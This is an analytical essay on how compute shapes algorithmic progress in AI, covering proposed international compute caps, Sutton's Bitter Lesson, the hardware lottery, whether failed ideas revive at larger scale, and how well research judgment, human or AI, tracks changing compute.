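Late in 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that China's leading company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. An 11-fold shortage of compute equals about 21 months of growth at fourfold a year. The two figures compare different models, but they suggest that better methods, better data and distillation made up for much of the shortage.

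### Limiting one run or limiting all compute

A rule can restrict the size of the largest training run or the total compute a developer has. The difference matters because researchers also use compute to test ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. If each run were capped at $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, could still do 500 runs at the cap and search thoroughly for savings that work below it. A cut in total compute would instead reduce the number of experiments of every size.

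The practical limits on developers in 2026, such as electricity, memory chips and export rules, mostly restrict total compute, but they also change which savings are worth having. When memory is scarce, mixture-of-experts is a poor choice because it uses more memory to reduce computation, and recurrent layers and compressed attention become more attractive.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the total FLOP and the hardware speed used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

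However, that half refers to the number of innovations, and a few innovations may provide most of the gain. If the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the doublings, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a cap could allow most innovations and still block most progress. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled each year. That is slower than the growth of the largest training runs, but a fixed cap would still become more restrictive over time.

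Developers could try to replace experiments with more research labour, including AI systems that do research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gain, examines this with a formula that economists use for production. If labour $L$ and compute $K$ both equal 1 today, and the two inputs have equal weight, the pace of progress is

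$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is negative, each input limits how much the other can contribute. The table applies the formula to a 90% cut in total compute, a case Davidson does not work out.

| $\rho$ | Highest pace, compute unchanged | Pace with a tenth of the compute and 10 times the labour | Highest pace with a tenth of the compute |
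|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| 0 | no limit | 1.0 | no limit |

At −0.4, roughly the value for American manufacturing, no amount of labour could restore even 60% of the original pace. At −0.2, enough labour could more than triple the original pace. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Researchers can design better experiments, stop bad ones early and extrapolate from smaller ones. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability.

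A commenter on Davidson's essay showed that the formula is not very reliable over such a range. Because it treats labour and compute symmetrically, people whose only computer was a man with an abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would speed up AI research only about fourfold.

The harder objection is that some ideas can be tested only in large runs. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so developers can now run far fewer experiments close to the size of the largest run than they could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. Josephson argues that an experiment on hundreds of H100s is small only compared with the largest runs, and is large enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Davidson's argument is reassuring for a developer whose medium-sized experiments keep growing, but it applies much less to one whose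 total compute is fixed, because that developer's medium-sized experiments stop growing too.

Davidson and Ho both think extreme acceleration on fixed hardware is possible but not the most likely outcome. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of a similar jump at about 15%.

### Would a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP hold?

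Proposals for a worldwide limit go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, and propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent it. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs alone. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites.

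At the speed of the DeepSeek and Meta runs, 16 H100s would take about three weeks to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and about six years to perform $10^{24}$. Being limited to 16 H100s would hardly hinder small-scale research, since Barnett found that eight would have been enough for half of the innovations he studied. Barnett also co-wrote the agreement, which restricts research into more capable AI because he and his co-authors expect models trained under the cap to keep improving.

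How soon that becomes a problem depends on how fast the required compute falls. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just above the cap. The table shows how long it would be until a developer could match R1 or Grok 4 with $10^{24}$ FLOP if the required compute kept falling at the same rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | R1's ability under the cap | Grok 4's ability under the cap |
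|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (the frozen-compute estimate) | 2.2 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 15 months | 5.7 years |
| 16-fold | 6 months | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 18 months |

The last two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. In that period, the largest runs were still growing and smaller models could be distilled from larger ones, so progress under a cap would probably be slower. It might still be fast, because Ho notes that some studies found very high rates even after trying to exclude distilled models.

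Forethought argues that a cap would hold better than its supporters assume. The agreement uses the 3-fold rate to justify its restrictions on research, but if much of that progress came from larger runs, a cap would slow it and make the restrictions less necessary. This argument is reasonable for new architectures but weaker for data and reinforcement learning environments, which developers can keep improving below the cap. Even at the slowest rate in the table, R1's ability would fit under the cap in just over two years, so a fixed limit would delay progress without stopping it. If governments later raised the limit, developers might find that ideas that had been of little use now gave large gains.

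### Holding back ideas while compute grows

AI 2040, a plan that Forethought discusses, would do the opposite by slowing algorithmic progress while letting the largest runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts that this would work, because ideas that depend on scale become easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold, and researchers would need little judgment to see that it was better.

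If the gain from an idea grew as compute to the power of 0.33, as the total gain does in Gundlach and colleagues' revised curves, it would increase about 100-fold over the six orders of magnitude of compute in the AI 2040 plan. A 1.5-fold improvement at $10^{26}$ FLOP, small enough for a team to attribute to tuning, would become roughly 150-fold at $10^{32}$. To suppress the idea, regulators would have to stop every team with access to large runs from trying even a crude version.

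Larger runs make such an idea easier to recognise, but someone still has to think of it and try it. Rules on publication and hiring could delay this, particularly if only a few closely watched organisations could train at the largest sizes. The estimate also assumes that there is an undiscovered idea with a scaling advantage like the Transformer's. Forethought treats the historical pattern as only moderate evidence that suppressing algorithms would fail, which seems right because so much of the pattern comes from a single change of architecture.

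## Is there a rule for which failed ideas more compute will revive?

Larger training runs can turn a marginal idea into a big gain, so it would help to know in advance which ideas to retest. The best-known candidate for a rule comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, where the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. His rule helps predict which kind of method will lose in the long run, but it is a poor guide to which particular failed ideas to retest.

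### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computation. The available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scaled up search (trying many possibilities) or learning.

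He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features and kept only convolution and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter.

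The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar case four decades earlier in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He compared a standard research computer, the PDP-10, with human vision. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel image, and he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations a second, making it 1.6 million times faster. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and he thought the lack of computing power forced researchers to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist, much like trying to build an aeroplane with a weak engine.

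*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied within three weeks. It accepts that the shortest path to AI may include a million times more compute, but says Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known is "simply false". It argues that a slow computer can do what a fast one does if people wait. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one image would take 160,000 seconds, just under two days. He had already used several times that much computer time, so he could have demonstrated a brute-force solution to vision if he had one.

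That was a fair test of whether anyone had a working vision program, but finding one can take far more compute than running it. AlexNet needs about 1.5 billion operations to label a photograph. At a million operations a second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, that would take 25 minutes, if the computer had enough memory. Training AlexNet at the same speed would take about 16,000 years. So Moravec was right that the lack of compute held the field back, even though the memo was also right that nobody had the program.

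*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes something close to a crossover from hand-crafted to learned programs. On computers that ran a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), the best vision programs were hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many parameters that learning set them better than programmers could. Software for reading printed text changed in a similar way. Good programs at around 10 MIPS used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and trainable ones appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS.

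Moravec (1998) writes in *ROBOT* that the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because funding fell and researchers moved to cheaper machines as computers improved. Chess was the main exception. Sutton complains that most AI researchers worked as if compute were constant, but for many of them it was constant during those years. Someone who built human knowledge into a program in 1975 was making a reasonable choice for the next 15 years.

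### How much structure to build in

Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, refined the rule in his half of the 2024 lecture with Wei, using the idea of "structure", meaning a method's inductive biases. A highly structured method does well with little compute but then levels off. A less structured one starts out worse but overtakes it as compute grows, and one with even less structure may need far more compute before it works at all. The best amount of structure therefore depends on the level of compute, data and algorithms. Chung thinks researchers are good at adding structure and bad at removing it, because they can publish a paper about a clever new component but get little credit for removing an old one.

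A toy formula shows why the best amount might fall. Suppose a designer builds in a share $s$ of the solution and the system learns the rest from $D$ examples:

$$\text{error} = B s^2 + \frac{V(1-s)}{D}$$

The first term is the harm from assumptions that are partly wrong, and the second is the error from having too few examples. The total error is lowest at $s = V/(2BD)$, as long as that is below 1, so with ten times as many examples, the best amount of structure is a tenth as large. If the assumptions are exactly right, $B$ is zero and building them in never hurts. Convolution's assumptions about photographs are roughly right, which may be why convolution lost its advantage over Vision Transformers without becoming a clear handicap.

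Chung's main example is the original Transformer. It had an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output, each with its own parameters. Separate parameters suit translation, where the input and output are in different languages. GPT models use one set of parameters for both. Chung argues that the separation makes little sense for a chatbot, whose answer becomes part of the next input.

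Chung and his colleagues fine-tuned PaLM and T5 on 1,832 academic tasks. PaLM has a single set of parameters, while T5 has a separate encoder and decoder. They spent 99% of their time on PaLM and three days on T5, but T5 gained more. Chung guesses that this was because the tasks had long inputs and short answers, which suited T5's separate parameters. If he is right, the value of the extra structure depended on the task as well as on compute.

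An audience member asked whether sharing parameters could itself count as more structure, and Chung conceded that the classification is somewhat subjective. This is a serious problem for using the rule to make predictions, because without an independent way to measure structure, anyone can decide afterwards that the winning method had less of it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued instead that ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software, not because they are better. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well but spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, which suit graphics cards much better. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two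 cores and four graphics cards.

Software had a similar effect. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, suited rules and logic but were awkward for writing neural networks. Even Sutton's chess example depended heavily on special hardware. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, although the machine had only about 1,000 MIPS for any other purpose.

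According to Hooker, cheaper compute helps some ideas more than others. LSTMs gained little from graphics cards, and recurrence came back after researchers adapted it to the hardware by changing its equations to run in parallel.

We can sometimes separate the effect of the kind of hardware from the effect of the amount of compute. Cireşan's digit network would presumably have learned just as well on an ordinary processor, but in months instead of days, because the graphics card performed the operations it needed faster. Separating the two is much harder for an idea that failed. Hooker admits that it is difficult to know whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, since developing a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million.

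*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about current chips, which may favour Transformers over text diffusion, a method that repeatedly refines a whole passage. Saphra and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that researchers can design algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet and so help create a market for it.

### Objections from both sides

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the famous successes were never pure search and learning. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, his point was that human choices of design and architecture made these methods work. Sutton had partly allowed for this, since he wanted people to build in methods for discovering things but not the discoveries themselves. Convolution is hard to fit into this distinction because it seems to be both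 a method for discovering things and a discovery that people built in.

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected in 2019 that the limit is often data rather than compute. A Go program can generate as many games as it likes because the rules are known exactly. A self-driving car can't generate real accidents that way, and where examples are scarce, human knowledge has to make up for the missing data. This is consistent with the toy formula, in which $D$ is the number of examples. If compute grows but the number of useful examples doesn't, the best amount of structure stays the same. The kind of data can matter too. Brown University (2026) reports that some models that generate 3D objects learn from fewer than a million examples, although its researchers say the efficiency of 3D data still needs to be measured properly.

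Other critics doubt that adding compute will keep helping. In a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argued that returns to scale are falling, citing small recent models that beat much larger old ones. But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. So these comparisons cast more doubt on parameter count as a measure of scale than on the value of adding compute.

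Sutskever's claim that research matters again is compatible with Sutton's rule. Sutskever expects to need large computers, but he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform today's models without new ideas.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb human knowledge from text, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Chung, however, presents GPT-style models as a success for less structure. Sutton proposed the rule and Chung is one of its strongest supporters, yet they disagree about the most important case of the past decade, so it is hard to see how anyone could apply the rule reliably to an obscure failure.

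### Ideas that have not come back

Boltzmann machines, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in the 1980s, are a general learning method with little human knowledge built in. They should be good candidates for revival. A Boltzmann machine assigns an energy $E$ to each pattern of on and off units, and low-energy patterns are more probable:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

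The sum $Z$ covers every possible pattern, and 100 units have about $10^{30}$ of them. A thousand times more compute allows an exact calculation for only ten more units, so researchers estimate what they need by random sampling, which is slow and noisy. Hinton's 2006 pretraining method used a simplified version of the model with no connections within a layer, but researchers dropped it once they could train deep networks directly. More compute made this idea less useful, although it was about as general as the methods Sutton favors.

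Capsule networks group units into "capsules" that each represent an object or part of one, including its position and orientation. Each capsule sends its output to the higher-level capsules that agree with it. Hinton and two colleagues at Google presented the best-known version in 2017, but capsule networks have not displaced convolution or Transformers. Sutton's rule and Hooker's account would each explain this. Sutton lists objects and space among the things not to build in. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics cards. Comparing capsules with convolution at several sizes, with equal FLOP and no limit on running time, would help to separate the two explanations.

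Hand-built knowledge bases are a clearer case. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as formal statements, and over the following decades his team entered millions of them. Faster computers could draw conclusions from the statements more quickly, but people still had to write them. A lack of suitable tools can't explain the outcome either, since LISP, Prolog and several special-purpose machines of the 1980s suited this kind of AI.

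None of this proves that an idea will never work. In 2000, someone could reasonably have listed neural networks among the ideas that more compute had failed to revive, and they later succeeded.

### The missing base rate

Researchers remember revivals because they make good stories and because the revived methods are in use. Few people write about an idea that failed in 1990, failed again in 2010 and would fail today. Suppose compute helped revive six ideas. If those six came from 60 failed ideas that had looked equally promising, the revival rate is one in ten, but if they came from 6,000, it is one in a thousand. The histories of the six revivals would be the same in both cases, but in the second case retesting old failures would mostly waste compute.

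In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) looked for signs of Sutton's lesson across computer vision. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading conference in the field, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five measures, including how far the paper relied on learning and how well its method would scale with computation. Average scores on those two measures rose, especially between 2015 and 2020. Scores for the use of search, the other half of Sutton's lesson, did not rise similarly.

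The link with citations was weak. The total score explained 17% of the variation in (log) citations among papers from 2015, the highest figure for any year, and 0.2% among papers from 2021. In 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to check the scores against, and information about which papers became famous may have influenced the language models' scoring. Even if the scores are accurate, they show that vision researchers moved towards scalable methods but don't measure how often failed ideas recovered.

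Other counts have the same gap. *Vision Language Models* (2025) sorts 26,104 abstracts from three conferences by topic, but conferences mostly accept papers that report success. A label can also stay in use after the idea behind it has been abandoned. *Position* (2026), based on 17,435 CVPR papers, found that work titled "unsupervised" increasingly relies on models that others had pretrained. In a keyword count, unsupervised learning would appear to have survived. Efros (2023), in *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, said that deep learning made 80% of vision papers from before 2013 obsolete, but his slides give no method, and the figure concerns ideas that had once worked.

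Jason Wei's half of the Stanford lecture includes a count of cases that weren't selected by their outcome, though it covers tasks instead of methods. He looked at how accuracy changed with scale on all 202 tasks in a large benchmark. On 33% of them, small models failed and accuracy then rose suddenly in larger ones. Another 29% improved smoothly, 22% stayed flat, 13% showed no clear relation to scale and 2% got worse. We don't know how many of the flat tasks would have improved in an even larger model.

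For methods, the nearest equivalent is a study that Chung described in the same lecture. He and his colleagues tried about 60 modifications of the Transformer and found that most made little difference, though he warned that the conclusion might be different now. Those modifications were mostly proposed improvements. To estimate how often more compute revives a failed idea, researchers would have to list failed ideas without regard to what happened to them later, then rerun a random sample at several levels of compute. No such study seems to exist.

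## Do lessons from past results mislead researchers as compute grows?

Nobody has measured how often more compute makes a failed idea work, so researchers use judgment to decide what to retest. They learn that judgment largely from past results, which depended on the compute available at the time. Compute has grown since, so a lesson that was correct when a researcher learned it may be wrong for the models they train now. This is a problem of nonstationary feedback, in which changing conditions alter what past results imply for the next decision.

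According to ChatTube's *Scaling and Advancements in Large Language Models (in 2023)*, a machine-written summary of a 2023 talk by Hyung Won Chung, researchers need to keep unlearning ideas that no longer hold and updating their intuitions. In Wei and Chung's 2024 lecture, Jason Wei said that someone who had trained only small models would have thought some tasks were impossible for language models, but larger models later learned them.

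The argument shows that old lessons can mislead researchers. How often this happens depends on how many of those lessons concern things that change with compute, and on how quickly researchers revise them.

### Taste as capital that wears out

One model, from discussions of automating AI research, treats research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue) as a kind of capital, like a factory's machines. A team gains taste from the experiments it runs or reads about. It loses taste as people forget or leave, and as the field moves on to problems unlike the ones they learned from. If a team runs $n$ experiments a year, each adds $g$ to its taste, and a share $\delta$ of the total wears out each year, the stock levels off at

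$$T = \frac{g n}{\delta}$$

Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a year, gains one unit of taste from each, and loses 10% of its taste a year. Its taste levels off at 1,000 units. If the field changes fast enough to wipe out half the team's taste each year, it levels off at 200. Hiring more people doesn't help in this model unless the team runs more experiments or learns more from each one. A growing compute budget may not help much either. If the largest training run grows as fast as a company's total compute, the company can run no more experiments near that size than before, and the lessons from those experiments are the most up to date.

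An outdated lesson can do more harm than a worn-out machine, which simply produces nothing, because the lesson can leave an expert worse off than a beginner. Someone who has learned that an idea fails nine times out of ten will avoid it even after more compute makes it work, while a beginner who picks ideas at random will sometimes try it.

### How much of the past to keep

In machine learning, concept drift is a change in the relation between what a system observes and what it should predict. It occurs in spam filtering when spammers change their wording. The usual remedy is to discard old data, but that leaves less data and makes the estimates noisier.

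Suppose an idea's true success rate rises by $d$ with each test, and a researcher estimates it by averaging the last $n$ tests. Her average is about $n/2$ tests out of date, so it is too low by about $dn/2$. Chance adds an error with variance $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance of a single test (at most 0.25 for a success or a failure). The expected squared error, and the memory that minimises it, are

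$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{d^2 n^2}{4}, \qquad n^{*} = \left(\frac{2v}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the success rate rises by half a percentage point per test, the most accurate estimate of the current rate averages about the last 27 tests. Averaging the last 100 would cut the noise to about 5 points but make the estimate 25 points too low. If the rate rises eight times as fast, the best number of tests to average falls to a quarter of that, or about 7.

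A researcher also chooses what to test, and learns nothing directly about ideas she doesn't try. Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines analysed the case where payouts change abruptly at unknown times. They studied two remedies, giving older results less weight and ignoring all but the most recent results.

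Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi let payouts drift as well as jump, and limited only the total change $V$ over $T$ choices. They measured the player's loss against someone who always picks the best machine of the moment. With a fixed number of machines, the smallest loss that any strategy can guarantee grows roughly as $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the total change keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices, so does this loss, which means the player keeps losing at a steady rate however much experience she has.

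Another of Garivier and Moulines's results applies to failed ideas. A player who almost never goes back to machines that look bad does well as long as nothing changes, but she can lose a lot when one of them becomes the best. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 choices and spends five of them, evenly spaced, on rechecking a rejected idea. If the idea starts to work at a random moment, she will take about 100 choices on average to try it again.

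### Twenty-five tests

In these models the player can't see why the payouts change. A researcher has an advantage, because she can find out how much compute each test used.

Suppose an idea succeeds in 2 of 20 small experiments and then in 4 of 5 large ones. The table shows four ways to estimate the chance that it works next time. In the discounted estimates, each experiment has 10% or 30% less weight than the next, and successes are assumed to be spread evenly within each group. The last column shows how many equally weighted experiments would give an estimate about as noisy.

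| Method | Estimated success rate | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 25 tests | 24% | 25 |
| Discount older tests by 10% each | 41% | 16 |
| Discount older tests by 30% each | 68% | 6 |
| Use only the large tests | 80% | 5 |

The pooled figure is probably too low for a large experiment and too high for a small one. The 80% comes from only five large tests, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. Still, the gap between small and large tests is unlikely to be luck. If size made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 180 chance of four or more of the six successes falling among the five large tests.

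Discounting older results helps here only because the large tests are also the most recent. Suppose the team runs five more small tests, perhaps for a model that has to fit on a phone, and all five fail. With the 10% discount, the estimate drops from 41% to 23%, although the team has learned nothing new about large experiments. If the team had recorded the size of each test, it would now have 2 successes in 25 small tests and 4 in 5 large ones, and its estimate for a large experiment would still be 80%.

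### Was compute just missing from the record?

In this example, the idea's value is a fixed function of compute, $V(\text{idea}, C)$. The feedback looks unstable only because the team didn't record $C$. Researchers who study concept drift call such a variable a hidden context. Once the team records it, the 20 small tests remain good evidence about small models, and together with the large tests they show a trend.

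But the function can also change over time. A test at $10^{20}$ FLOP in 2020 and another at $10^{20}$ FLOP in 2026 may give different results because data, software and tuning have improved. *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* describes an example from Tay's work at Google. He and his colleagues trained the PaLM models a little longer, using about 0.1% more compute, with a mixture of objectives that included filling in missing stretches of text. On some difficult tasks, the new models with 8 or 62 billion parameters matched the original PaLM with 540 billion. Earlier estimates of the compute those tasks required would have had to be revised sharply downward.

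*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that training at scale requires large datasets, ways to split the work across machines, good methods for choosing settings, and tools to catch numerical instability. It claims that smooth improvement over many orders of magnitude became visible only after researchers had largely met these requirements. Poor infrastructure could therefore explain why a large run failed before then, and recording the run's FLOP count wouldn't reveal this.

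The team could also record the data, base model, software and tuning for each test, but each added variable splits the tests into smaller groups. Splitting 25 tests by two levels of compute, two datasets and two base models gives eight groups of about three tests each. The team can avoid some of this splitting by rerunning a few old tests at their original compute with current methods. If the results haven't changed, the older tests are probably still usable.

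Past results do not cover scales that nobody has tried. Suppose the small tests used $10^{18}$ FLOP and had a 10% success rate, while the large ones used $10^{21}$ FLOP and had an 80% success rate. A standard S-shaped curve through these two points predicts a success rate above 99% at $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the points are equally consistent with a benefit that peaks and then shrinks. Forethought describes a possible world where each range of compute has its own pool of useful improvements, which becomes available as budgets grow and is gradually exhausted by researchers. There, the number and importance of the ideas found in one range would be a poor guide to the next.

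### What researchers report

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. One of them said that running many small experiments would have limited value if the results didn't carry over to larger scales, and gave two examples of methods that may fail at small scale. The first was generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

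Both methods in these examples already worked to some extent at small scale. The first GANs, in 2014, were small but could produce recognisable handwritten digits, and Ziegler and colleagues had some success with human preferences on a GPT-2 model in 2019. Scale probably made both methods much more useful, but they did not depend on it to work at all.

Another interviewee argued that analysing past experiments gives only limited guidance about future directions, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can learn to choose experiments. If so, outdated results do less damage than the argument suggests, because they were never a very good guide.

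The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go if AI workers ran them at smaller scales wherever possible. One researcher estimated 5% faster, another estimated 15% to 20%, and another estimated they would go ten times as fast. The question was about speed, but the wide range of answers suggests that experienced researchers disagree about how often a small experiment can replace a large one.

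Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. One described new training methods that "haven't ever worked on small models, but now work", and thought this would make frontier research hard for AI systems because they had mostly done things that people had done before. Another asked what to conclude when an AI agent tests an architecture and reports that the architecture failed, since either one could be at fault. The same doubt applies when people report failures. This participant also said that much of the work, such as dealing with problems in large computing clusters, wouldn't appear in a typical research paper, so a later reader often can't tell what went wrong.

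These thirteen people are not a representative sample. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Both sets of interviews took place before OpenAI released o1. The interviews support the premise that some methods need scale, but neither set measured how often experience had led a researcher to the wrong choice.

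### Lessons that last

Much of what researchers learn has little to do with compute. A comparison needs a well-tuned baseline and enough repeated runs to rule out luck, whatever the size of the model. One of Owen's participants estimated that debugging, broadly defined, takes about 70% of coding time. Most of the skill of finding errors in small models carries over to large ones. According to Forethought's interviewees, large experiments lose little time to bugs because researchers often run them at small scale first. Most of the component changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to give about the same benefit at any scale.

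Lessons about which research direction to take are the most likely to become outdated. Six of Owen's eight participants stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, although these seem to take little time. One said that if the topic is unimportant, the rest of the project will be too. A researcher could therefore lose a year to one outdated belief about direction, even if she is right about nearly everything she does each day.

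Larger experiments may partly make up for poor research taste because, as Forethought points out, scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice as runs grow. In the invented comparison of methods A and B, B's lead at $10^{24}$ FLOP was more than eight times the typical variation between random seeds. But a team that rejected B at $10^{18}$ FLOP may never run it at $10^{24}$.

Old successes can mislead researchers in a similar way. A team may keep using a data filter that helped its small models after the filter has stopped helping. The team will find out only if it trains a large model without the filter, and it has little reason to try that while everything seems to work.

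### Why researchers seldom retest failures

Tay attributes much of the problem to cost. Measuring a whole scaling curve for every new idea is expensive, so researchers usually judge an idea at a single point on its curve. He worries that they could discard a good idea early because it made little difference in a small model. He also notes that a large test can be hard to interpret, since an idea may fail because of an unrelated problem with training at that scale.

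One alternative he considers is a tournament in which researchers try every idea at 100 million parameters, the survivors at 1 billion, and the survivors of that round at 10 billion. He thinks this could take a prohibitive amount of compute. If compute grows with the square of model size, one run at 10 billion parameters takes as much as 10,000 runs at 100 million. A tournament that cuts 100 ideas to 10 and then to 1 would still take only 11% more compute than the final run alone. But it would eliminate 90 ideas based on small-model results, including any method like B. Keeping 50 ideas and then 25 would make it less likely that researchers drop methods that only do well at larger scales, but would take more compute than 25 of the largest runs.

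In Wei and Chung's lecture, Wei suggests an approach that takes fewer resources, which is to plot a scaling curve for any research result. For example, a researcher who has fine-tuned a model can repeat the experiment with half the data. If performance barely changes, more data probably won't help, but if it drops a lot, more data might. Varying the compute in the same way would show which abandoned methods had been catching up with the baseline as compute increased.

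Incentives probably discourage retesting too, though there seems to be no direct evidence on how much. Suppose a new idea has a 5% chance of working and an old failure has a 1% chance of working now, and both take the same effort to test and bring the same reward if they work. Each researcher does better to try the new idea, even if the field has 5,000 old failures and about 50 of them would now work.

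## Can learned research judgment take compute into account?

A language model can learn from far more experiments than any researcher could read about, so it could in principle learn how results change with compute. AI systems already beat experts at predicting some research results. But most of the systems tested learned from small experiments, or from descriptions of ideas that didn't list compute separately. Few studies have checked whether their judgment holds for larger runs.

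### Predicting which idea wins

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could read descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs. With a search tool for older papers, the fine-tuned model chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning did no better than guessing.

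Of 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%), and a majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. On unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy to only 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because it had more recent knowledge of AI research.

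Each example consists of a research goal, two descriptions and a winner, with no separate entry for compute. If the descriptions don't mention model size either, a predictor trained mostly on results from small models could be right about most pairs and still be wrong about large models.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a skill closer to a researcher's daily work. On each of eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, the AI system designs experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best human attempt is the baseline. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the AI system needs 20, the system's compute multiplier is 2.

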